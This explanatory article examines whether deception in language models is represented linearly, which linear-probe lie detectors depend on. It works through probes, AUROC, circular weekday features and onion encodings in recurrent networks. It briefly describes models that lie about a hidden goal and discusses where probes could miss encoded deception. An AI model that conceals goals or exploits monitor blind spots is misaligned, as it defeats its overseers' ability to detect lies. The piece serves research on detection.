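# Nonlinear features in neural networks and the claim that deception is represented linearly

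## What a linear representation claim says, and why deception detection relies on it

As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the input, such as the language or tone of a text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each such property corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, much as north is a direction on a map. Many researchers who try to detect deception in AI models rely on this idea, because if deception has a direction, a simple tool called a linear probe can measure how far a model's internal state lies along it.

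Few people used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" before 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Over the same period, researchers found exceptions to the hypothesis. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, mark an item's position by magnitude instead of direction. These exceptions leave open whether the hypothesis holds for the concepts that matter to a deception detector.

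### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In large models, this vector has thousands of entries.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations encode. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature as a function that gives every text a number, such as 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it is not. A graded property such as positive sentiment can take values in between. Beyond that, the term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized the hypothesis, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, a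 property that people can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. They leaned towards the third but thought it unwise to commit to any of them early.

To see what it means for a feature to have a direction, suppose a layer's activation has only three numbers. The network adds (2, 0, 1) to the activation when a text is in French and (0, 3, 0) when it is a question. A French statement then produces (2, 0, 1), an English question produces (0, 3, 0), and a French question produces their sum, (2, 3, 1). The vector (2, 0, 1) is the direction of the French feature. For a half-French text, the network might add (1, 0, 0.5), which points the same way and is half as long.

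Elhage and colleagues write the general case as a weighted sum. If the features have values x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, then

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. The network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is in French or whether a speaker is lying. The hypothesis is about how the activation represents the result.

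### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers: a researcher can place one at every layer and take a measurement without disturbing the network. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each entry of the activation, and a single number b. For an activation h it computes

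w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and gives its verdict by the sign. A positive result means that the feature is present and a negative result means that it is absent. In the invented example, the weights (2, 0, 1) with b = −2.5 make a probe for French. The French question (2, 3, 1) gets 4 + 0 + 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the English question (0, 3, 0) gets −2.5. The question feature has no influence on the score, because the probe puts zero weight on the only entry that it changes.

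To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with known labels through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b while the model stays fixed. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They also warn that a probe with too many inputs may simply fit its training examples. The probe should therefore be judged only on examples it was not trained on.

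*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also uses a simpler method that needs no optimiser. It subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. Suppose two deceptive examples have activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two honest ones have (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The averages are (4, 1, 1) for the deceptive examples and (1, 2, 0) for the honest ones, so w is (3, −1, 1). With the threshold halfway between the averages, b is −6.5. A new activation of (2, 0, 1) scores 6 − 0 + 1 − 6.5 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so the probe labels it deceptive.

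Most of the difficulty is in labeling the training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of examples that contain the same factual statement, preceded by instructions to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. The researchers insert the statement themselves instead of letting the model write it. They also discard the activations at the last five tokens, so that the probe has to use the model's state before the statement is complete and cannot just detect whether the finished statement is true.

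An activation can contain a fact that a linear probe cannot detect, because no weighted sum of the activation's values brings it out. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could find the lion in it quickly. The restriction to weighted sums is partly why linear probes are appealing. A more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself from other information in the activation, and a researcher would then learn little from its success about what the model had already computed.

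### Scoring a detector with AUROC

A probe produces a score, and its user must choose a threshold above which an answer is flagged as deceptive. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of deceptive cases caught against the share of honest cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Medical researchers interpret the AUROC the same way when they compare how well diagnostic tests separate sick patients from healthy ones, as in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*.

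Suppose a detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair the wrong way round.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) prefer AUROC to accuracy in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* because AUROC measures only ranking, while accuracy can look poor merely because of a badly chosen threshold. But AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers produces about a hundred false alarms for each lie, even if it catches every lie. AUROC also depends on the cases tested, so a different set of lies can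 give a different figure.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues describe the hypothesis as two properties that a network might have. The first is decomposability, which means that one can describe the network's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. The second is linearity, which means that each feature corresponds to a direction. They thought both properties were widespread. Part of their evidence came from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

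The linear representation hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defined the weak form in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) as the claim that "some or many" of the features a network uses correspond to directions. The strong form is the claim that all of them do, "or the vast majority". Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned that finding many linear features is not strong evidence that the remaining features are linear too.

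The qualification "or the vast majority" matters because one nonlinear feature would refute a claim about all features but not a claim about most of them. Lee and colleagues leave it out, and below, the strong hypothesis also means all features. That version is false, as they conclude from the circular and magnitude-based codes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that researchers do not fully agree on what "linear" should mean, and some definitions require more than a direction. Keeping the qualification would not help a deception detector much, because even if 95% of features were linear, deception could be among the other 5%.

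Lee and colleagues argue that the weak hypothesis, by contrast, is hardly scientific, because no observation could count against it. Whenever someone finds a nonlinear feature, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only claims that some features are linear, and that this was never one of them. Evidence that one feature is linear also doesn't show that another is. Even two studies that both report a direction for gender may have examined different things, such as pairs of words like "king" and "queen" in one and gender bias in sentences about nurses in the other.

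### What a deception detector needs

Researchers look inside the model because its words may not reveal a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has it, so only that model is lying. Nobody could tell the two apart from the text alone, but their activations might differ. Hopkins and colleagues say that a reliable lie detector would make concealment harder, though it would not make a model aligned with its developers' intentions. Probes also take little compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into use in its Gemini models, though to catch misuse by users and not deception by the model.

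Researchers often give only a very short argument from the linear representation hypothesis to a deception detector. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) cite earlier work as showing that "key behavioral concepts are linearly represented" and infer that probes should be able to detect those concepts. They add that in practice probes seem to pick up accidental correlations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also cites the hypothesis when introducing its linear probes. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) writes that work on the internal mechanisms of deception often relies on probes trained to recognise statements that the model internally represents as false.

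The weak hypothesis cannot support this inference, because it would be true of a model that had directions for French and for questions but none for deception. A linear probe for deception would be useless in that model. The strong hypothesis would support the inference, but it is much broader than a deception probe requires. Smith mentions one safety strategy that does seem to depend on the strong hypothesis, which is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. If some features are not directions, a catalogue of directions will miss them. A deception probe requires only that the model encode deception in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, regardless of how the model arranges the days of the week.

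What the detector needs is therefore an intermediate claim, the restricted claim: models represent deception-relevant concepts linearly, whatever holds for other concepts.

Where reliable labels exist, a developer should test the probe directly instead of relying on the claim. But labels for deception are hard to get, since someone has to establish what the model believed. When Hopkins and colleagues had a second AI model review their candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed. And a developer would most want the detector to work on lies that nobody has caught yet, which have no labels at all. Without labels, a probe that detects nothing could mean that the model is honest, or that it is encoding the deception in a form the probe cannot detect. The developer needs some reason to believe the first explanation, and the restricted claim is meant to supply part of that reason. Another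 option is to give up linearity, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do with one of their probes, a small neural network that requires far fewer assumptions about how a model encodes a concept.

The one-sentence version of the restricted claim is not specific enough to test. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and an evaluation distribution, which is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the claim is supposed to hold. By their definition, a model represents a feature linearly if some linear function of its activations predicts the feature's value on those inputs with an average error below a stated limit. The choice of inputs can decide whether the claim holds. They cite GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, which solved 75% of the problems on one test of "king is to queen" analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

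The restricted claim also doesn't explain why deception should be represented linearly, and better measurement alone will not fix this. The strong hypothesis held that every feature has a direction, so anyone who believed it had a reason to expect one for deception. The circular and magnitude-based codes are counterexamples to that hypothesis, so it no longer provides that reason. Defenders of the restricted claim can reply that days of the week and positions in a sequence have nothing to do with lying, but they could make the same kind of reply whichever features turned out to be nonlinear.

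## Circular features for days and months

The best-known counterexample to the strong hypothesis is the circular representation of days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. The circle puts Sunday next to Monday, as in the week, whereas a single direction would put the days along a line with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends.

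Later papers have found the same circle in other models. They have also cast doubt on whether models calculate with dates by moving around the circle, and on whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything.

### What makes a feature irreducible

Two-dimensional patterns are common, and most don't contradict the hypothesis. If a model had one direction for latitude and another for longitude, a plot of city names would fill a plane, but each feature would still be an ordinary direction. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for features that are truly two-dimensional.

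The paper uses a broader definition, in which a feature gives each input a list of numbers instead of a single number. A feature is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two groups, a and b, that are either statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active at the same time. If the groups are independent, the feature is "separable", and the paper's example is latitude and longitude. If they are never active together, it is a "mixture", and the example is a dog's breed, where each breed has its own direction. All other features are irreducible.

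A circle of radius 1 shows how a feature can fail both conditions. If a point's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1, so the first coordinate carries information about the second. This remains true however the axes are rotated, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The points also don't gather on a straight line, as many of them would if the circle were made of two features that were never active at the same time.

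Real activations are noisy and never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation, which is high for an irreducible feature. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, which is low for an irreducible feature; for example, no line passes through more than two corners of a regular heptagon. The scores make irreducibility a matter of degree, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree may be subjective.

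### Finding the circles

The search used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Two directions would be enough to rebuild every point on a circle, but nearly every point would need both, and training penalises using several directions at once. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions spaced around the circle, each covering a short stretch. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a program that groups similar directions should put the whole set in one cluster.

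Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone and plotted the result along its principal components, the axes on which the points vary most. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the two scores, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. The distance from the centre varied with how strongly the feature was active, so the shape was closer to a cone than a flat ring.

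The researchers inspected about 2,000 clusters from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and again found circular features for the days and the months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible, and they don't know why. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may have missed them, or the researchers may not have recognised them. The small number of findings is therefore weak evidence that other concepts are one-dimensional, since the search would have missed any shape that nobody recognised in a two-dimensional plot.

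### What a linear probe can read from a circle

Some linear probes still work on a circular feature. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and day k is placed at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, its coordinates are (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), and the seven days are the vertices of a regular heptagon.

A probe whose weights point towards Monday scores each day by the cosine of its angle from Monday. Monday scores cos 0 = 1, its neighbours Tuesday and Sunday score cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62, and the other four days score below zero. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Monday from the other days, and the same method works for every other day. So the property "it is Monday" is linearly decodable, even though the day of the week is not represented along a single direction.

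A probe can also pick out any run of adjacent days if its weights point at the middle of the run. For the weekend, Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90, and Friday and Monday, the next highest, score 0.22.

A linear probe in this plane cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Its decision boundary is a straight line, which crosses a circle at most twice, but the correct answer changes six times around the week, from yes on Monday to no on Tuesday to yes on Wednesday and so on. There are 126 ways to divide the seven days into a "yes" group and a "no" group with at least one day in each. A linear probe can produce only the 42 in which the "yes" days form an unbroken run around the circle.

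Such a failure can look like partial success. Suppose a researcher trains the difference-of-averages probe from the previous section to distinguish Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Its weights will point towards Wednesday, and it will rank 8 of the 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. The researcher might conclude that the model represents the concept linearly but weakly, when no straight line in the plane can separate the two groups.

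| Day | Weights towards Monday | Weights towards the weekend | Weights towards Wednesday | Weights towards Wednesday, on a circle that turns three times a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
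| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The last column of the table covers points that don't all lie in a plane. Seven points can span up to six dimensions, and if they do, a linear probe can separate any group of days from the rest, including Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day, and the seven averages, or centroids, span six dimensions.

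The extra dimensions may hold further circles. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes word embeddings of the months, built from Wikipedia text, in which the first two components form a circle that turns once a year and the next two form a circle that turns twice. For the days, a circle that turned three times a week would make Monday, Wednesday and Friday neighbours. A probe pointing towards Wednesday on that circle could separate them from the other days with a threshold of zero. A probe using only circles that turn once and twice a week could not, because its answer could switch between yes and no at most four times around the week, and this grouping needs six switches.

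But circles with higher frequencies tend to be weaker. In the month embeddings, the two components of the first circle have strengths (eigenvalues) of 2.17 and 1.59, against 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circles to how often words occur together and derives a rapid fall in strength as frequency rises. A probe that relies on a weak circle needs large weights, which also amplify the noise. Seven points in a plane would span six dimensions after almost any small random disturbance, so the fact that the centroids do so means little. How well a probe could pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday in a real model depends on how far the centroids lie outside the plane.

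Ordinary text also adds scatter. In excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day spread over about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift reduced the spread to 0.23. Even without the correction, the researchers could identify the day that ended an excerpt with near-perfect accuracy if they read the activation at the day's own token.

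### Changing the day inside the model

A plot of activations cannot show whether a model uses the circle. GPT-2 has a circle in its activations, yet it can barely do arithmetic with dates. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and every interval from one to seven days, and similar prompts for months.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
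|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Researchers then tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B causally use these circular features by intervening to make the model process "Monday" as if it were "Thursday".

1. They recorded the activations at the token that names the day and kept the five principal components.
2. They fitted two linear probes to those five numbers, one to predict cos 2πk/7 and the other to predict sin 2πk/7. Together the probes define the plane in which the days come closest to a circle.
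3. They moved the activation's position in that plane to Thursday's point on the ideal circle. This point came from the formula and not from a recording of a real Thursday prompt.
4. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover "Monday" from another copy of the information there.
5. They let the model finish and compared its scores for the old answer, Wednesday, and the new one, Saturday.

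In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a real Thursday prompt. It usually had a stronger effect than copying only the five components from that prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. A circle from the autoencoder search worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference between the two answers' scores after the edit (lower means a stronger effect) was −2.01 with the autoencoder circle and −2.58 with the fitted circle.

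The researchers also moved the activation to positions across the disc, including many that no real prompt produces. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

Because step 4 removes everything else, the experiment shows that the circle is sufficient for the later layers to identify which day the prompt named. It doesn't show what those layers do with the information. Engels and colleagues list this among their limits. Their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, and they had not settled whether models use these features in a way that requires them to be nonlinear. They also describe the circles as linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat plane. Chris Olah and other interpretability researchers discussed this distinction in response to an early version of the paper.

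### How Llama adds days

The model might add days by rotating points around the circle. To add two days to Monday, it would rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a full turn to reach Wednesday. Small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) do something similar, and Engels and colleagues suggested that the language models might too.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for days, months, hours and ordinary addition.

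The researchers first located where the model combines the two inputs. They trained a procedure to find a small subspace of the activation (at most 16 dimensions) that holds one piece of information, such as the starting month. If copying that subspace from one prompt into another changes the answer as expected, the subspace holds that information. They could swap the starting date or the interval separately with over 90% accuracy at the last token of the date questions, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Right after that part, the separate inputs were much harder to swap, and the combined answer had appeared.

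They used the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues and found the circle of starting days in layer after layer at the token that names the day. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The most direct evidence came from copying activations between tasks. Copying the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make the model print 14 (6 + 8). It sometimes printed 114, perhaps because date questions never require a hundreds digit. Counting both answers, the intervention produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer "February".

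The errors also fit this account. If the model rotated a circle, crossing from December to January would be no harder than any other step. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered all the questions that stayed within the calendar year but only 55% of those that ran past December. For days, the figures were 95% and 65%. Mistral made a similar mistake in the earlier study, failing all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later, where a full turn of the circle would lead back to the starting day.

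These results narrow the conclusion of Engels and colleagues without contradicting their interventions. Engels's team edited the token that names the day, in early layers, and the answer changed to match. This would be expected if the model later looked up the point on the circle and converted it to a number. Feucht's team instead edited the last token, where the addition happens. The circle can carry the day to the calculation without being used in the calculation itself. However, the later work does undercut the earlier paper's description of the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, at least in Llama-3.1-8B.

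The model still uses circles when it adds in base 10. It represents the sum itself as positions on several circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one point. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to these circles. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain addition and from 92% to 41% on intervals of up to a week. So the model does compute with circular features, although their periods come from decimal numbers and not from the calendar. This arguably counts more against the strong hypothesis than a circle of weekdays that only stores the input.

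The account is weakest for the days of the week. To predict the model's answers, the researchers had to count Monday as 5 in one experiment and as 2 in another, where Saturday was 0. They call this messy and have no good explanation. To steer the model with the number circles, they also had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the steering worked much better for some prompts than for others. They studied one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

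### A continuous ring or seven separate states

If the seven days lie on a circle, the positions between them might also have meaning. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight between the two days, or uncertainty about which day is meant. Engels and colleagues found some support for the time-of-day interpretation. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation a little towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday.

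Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, offered stronger evidence of continuity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because the model gives most of its probability to the right day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, which fell to 0.89 when distances between the activations were measured in straight lines. For months, the correlations were 0.89 along the curves and 0.53 in straight lines.

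They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. The probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along a straight line, which cuts through the inside of the ring. The outputs' total deviation from the model's normal ones was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. Adding a fixed vector to an activation is a common way to steer a model, and these results suggest that it works poorly for a feature with this shape. The authors left concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work, because a model's output shows the structure of those concepts less directly than it shows the structure of the days.

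Gupta and colleagues object that layer 28 is too late to test what the model represents. Llama has only 32 layers, so a change at layer 28 passes almost directly into the output probabilities, which can always vary smoothly. They instead took the token that names the day in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved its activation around the same kind of curve at layer 2. The output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and shifting quickly in between. They saw the same steps when they repeated the test on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions.

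Gupta's team measured the steps by calculating how much a tiny movement along the ring at layer 2 changes the activation at a late layer. In Llama, the effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie where small movements have little effect, so the pattern suggests that the days are normal states and the points between them are not. The team warns that researchers do not yet know how reliable this sign is.

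They also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Putting a clock time before the day in a sentence moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Words unrelated to time, as in "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the ring. In another test, the model had to predict the hour at which, for example, a train leaves on Wednesday. Pushing the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equal push off the ring, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours.

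This is a fairly good response to the early-and-late finding but only a partial one to Wurgaft and colleagues, whose measurements stand and concern the day the model is about to name, not the day it has just read. Models commonly produce answers that are 60% Friday and 40% Saturday, so a representation close to the output may well vary smoothly between the two. The gaps between days may also not be completely empty. Gupta's sample of web text contained only excerpts ending in the name of a day, so it could not include the "weekend" that appeared between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral.

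If the week is seven separate states, a defender of the strong hypothesis might reply that it is seven ordinary features, each with its own direction, rather than one circular feature. One of Gupta's results seems to support this reply. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. The activation's direction represented the day and its length represented something like confidence, much as a half-French text had a shorter French vector in the earlier example.

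But ordinary features can also be added together, which creates ambiguity when seven directions share one plane. Half of Monday's vector plus half of Wednesday's gives a vector of length 0.62 in Tuesday's direction. Within the plane, a model that added them could not distinguish "Monday or Wednesday" from "probably Tuesday". The activations that Gupta and colleagues recorded avoid this problem because, for days two or three apart, they gathered near one candidate or the other instead of between them.

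The directions would stop interfering in this way if the days spread far enough outside the plane. If the circles that turn once, twice and three times a week were equally strong, all seven days would be the same distance apart, like breeds of dog that each have their own direction. The week would then be a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, and therefore reducible. Their scores cannot rule this out, because they computed them on two-dimensional slices of each cluster. The second circle is faint in the month embeddings, which counts against equally strong circles, but those embeddings are simple word vectors, not language model activations.

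## Magnitude-based "onion" encodings in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorise and repeat short sequences of symbols. The smallest networks stored a symbol along roughly the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude, with the first symbol largest and each later one smaller. Unlike the days on the circle of weekdays, positions in this code have no directions of their own. The researchers called the code an "onion representation" because a reader has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

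Neither linear probes nor an ordinary nonlinear probe could decode these sequences. Later work found a similar but more complicated code in another recurrent network. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown an onion code in a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

### The network and the task

A recurrent network carries a single activation, called its hidden state, from each item of a sequence to the next. By the end of the input, everything the network remembers must be in that one vector. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by mixing the old one with a newly computed candidate:

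new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

At every step, the network computes the update gate z, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. If that value is close to 0, the gate is closed and the entry keeps its old value, while if it is close to 1, the candidate overwrites the entry.

In the repeat task, the network receives between one and nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a marker. It must then output the symbols in the same order, with each output becoming its next input. The researchers trained GRUs with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 new ones. Networks of the two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of the test sequences without a mistake, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

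### Three hypotheses about how the sequence is stored

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that the network uses a separate subspace, or group of directions, for each position. If so, copying one subspace from another sequence's hidden state should change one symbol and leave the others unchanged. For example, they would copy the first and third subspaces from the state for "b 4 a 1" into the state for "X d Y c" and check whether the network then output "b d a c". They used a training procedure to search for the best subspaces by rotating the state and assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position.

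Their second guess was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, such as "bd", "da" and "ac". Pairs would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing "d" it could find the pair beginning with "d" and produce "a" next. This can't be the whole method, because it fails when a symbol occurs twice.

Both guesses failed for the networks with 48 and 64 entries, so the researchers looked at the update gates. In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates closed abruptly, at different times for different groups of entries, and each group kept its values from that moment. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together.

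Gates that close gradually can produce an onion encoding, in which the same entries hold several symbols at different magnitudes. Suppose the gates are at 0.5 for the first symbol, 0.2 for the second and 0.05 for the third. Each later update shrinks what is already there, so the first symbol ends up with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38, the second with 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the third with 0.05.

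To test this third hypothesis, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol. To replace the symbol at position j, they added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a scale that depends only on the position:

s = gγʲ + βj + b

Here g sets the starting scale, γ is the factor by which it shrinks from one position to the next, βj adds a term that changes linearly with position j, and b adds a constant. If g = 1, γ = 0.4 and both β and b are zero, the scale is 0.4 at position 1, 0.16 at position 2 and 0.064 at position 3. Changing the second symbol from "d" to "c" would then mean subtracting 0.16 times the vector for "d" and adding 0.16 times the vector for "c".

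The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Size of hidden state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The decay is essential to the result. When the researchers fixed both γ and β at 1, accuracy dropped to 21%.

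The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion encoding. Csordás and colleagues explain that g, γ, β and b have separate values for every entry of the state. The formula can therefore make some entries fade early and others late, which roughly imitates separate subspaces. For the same reason, the fitted scale can both shrink a symbol's vector and change its direction, so "same direction, different magnitude" is a simplification even for the small networks. The evidence for an onion in the small networks is that the onion edit works where edits based on either kind of subspace fail, and that the networks' gates close as the hypothesis predicts.

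### Peeling the layers

The smallest possible onion encoding stores two tokens in one number. If the tokens s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1, that number can be h = s₁ + 0.1s₂.

| First token s₁ | Second token s₂ | Stored number h | h − s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

A threshold at zero identifies the first token perfectly. No threshold does so for the second token, because its value alternates −1, +1, −1, +1 as h increases. A threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by predicting +1 whenever h is above −1. Once the first token is known, subtracting its value from h leaves −0.1 or +0.1, and a threshold at zero then identifies the second token perfectly too.

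The alternation increases with every layer. Adding a third token with weight 0.01 gives eight possible values of h, and the third token's value switches seven times along the line. In general, the token at position k switches 2ᵏ − 1 times, so the ninth switches 511 times.

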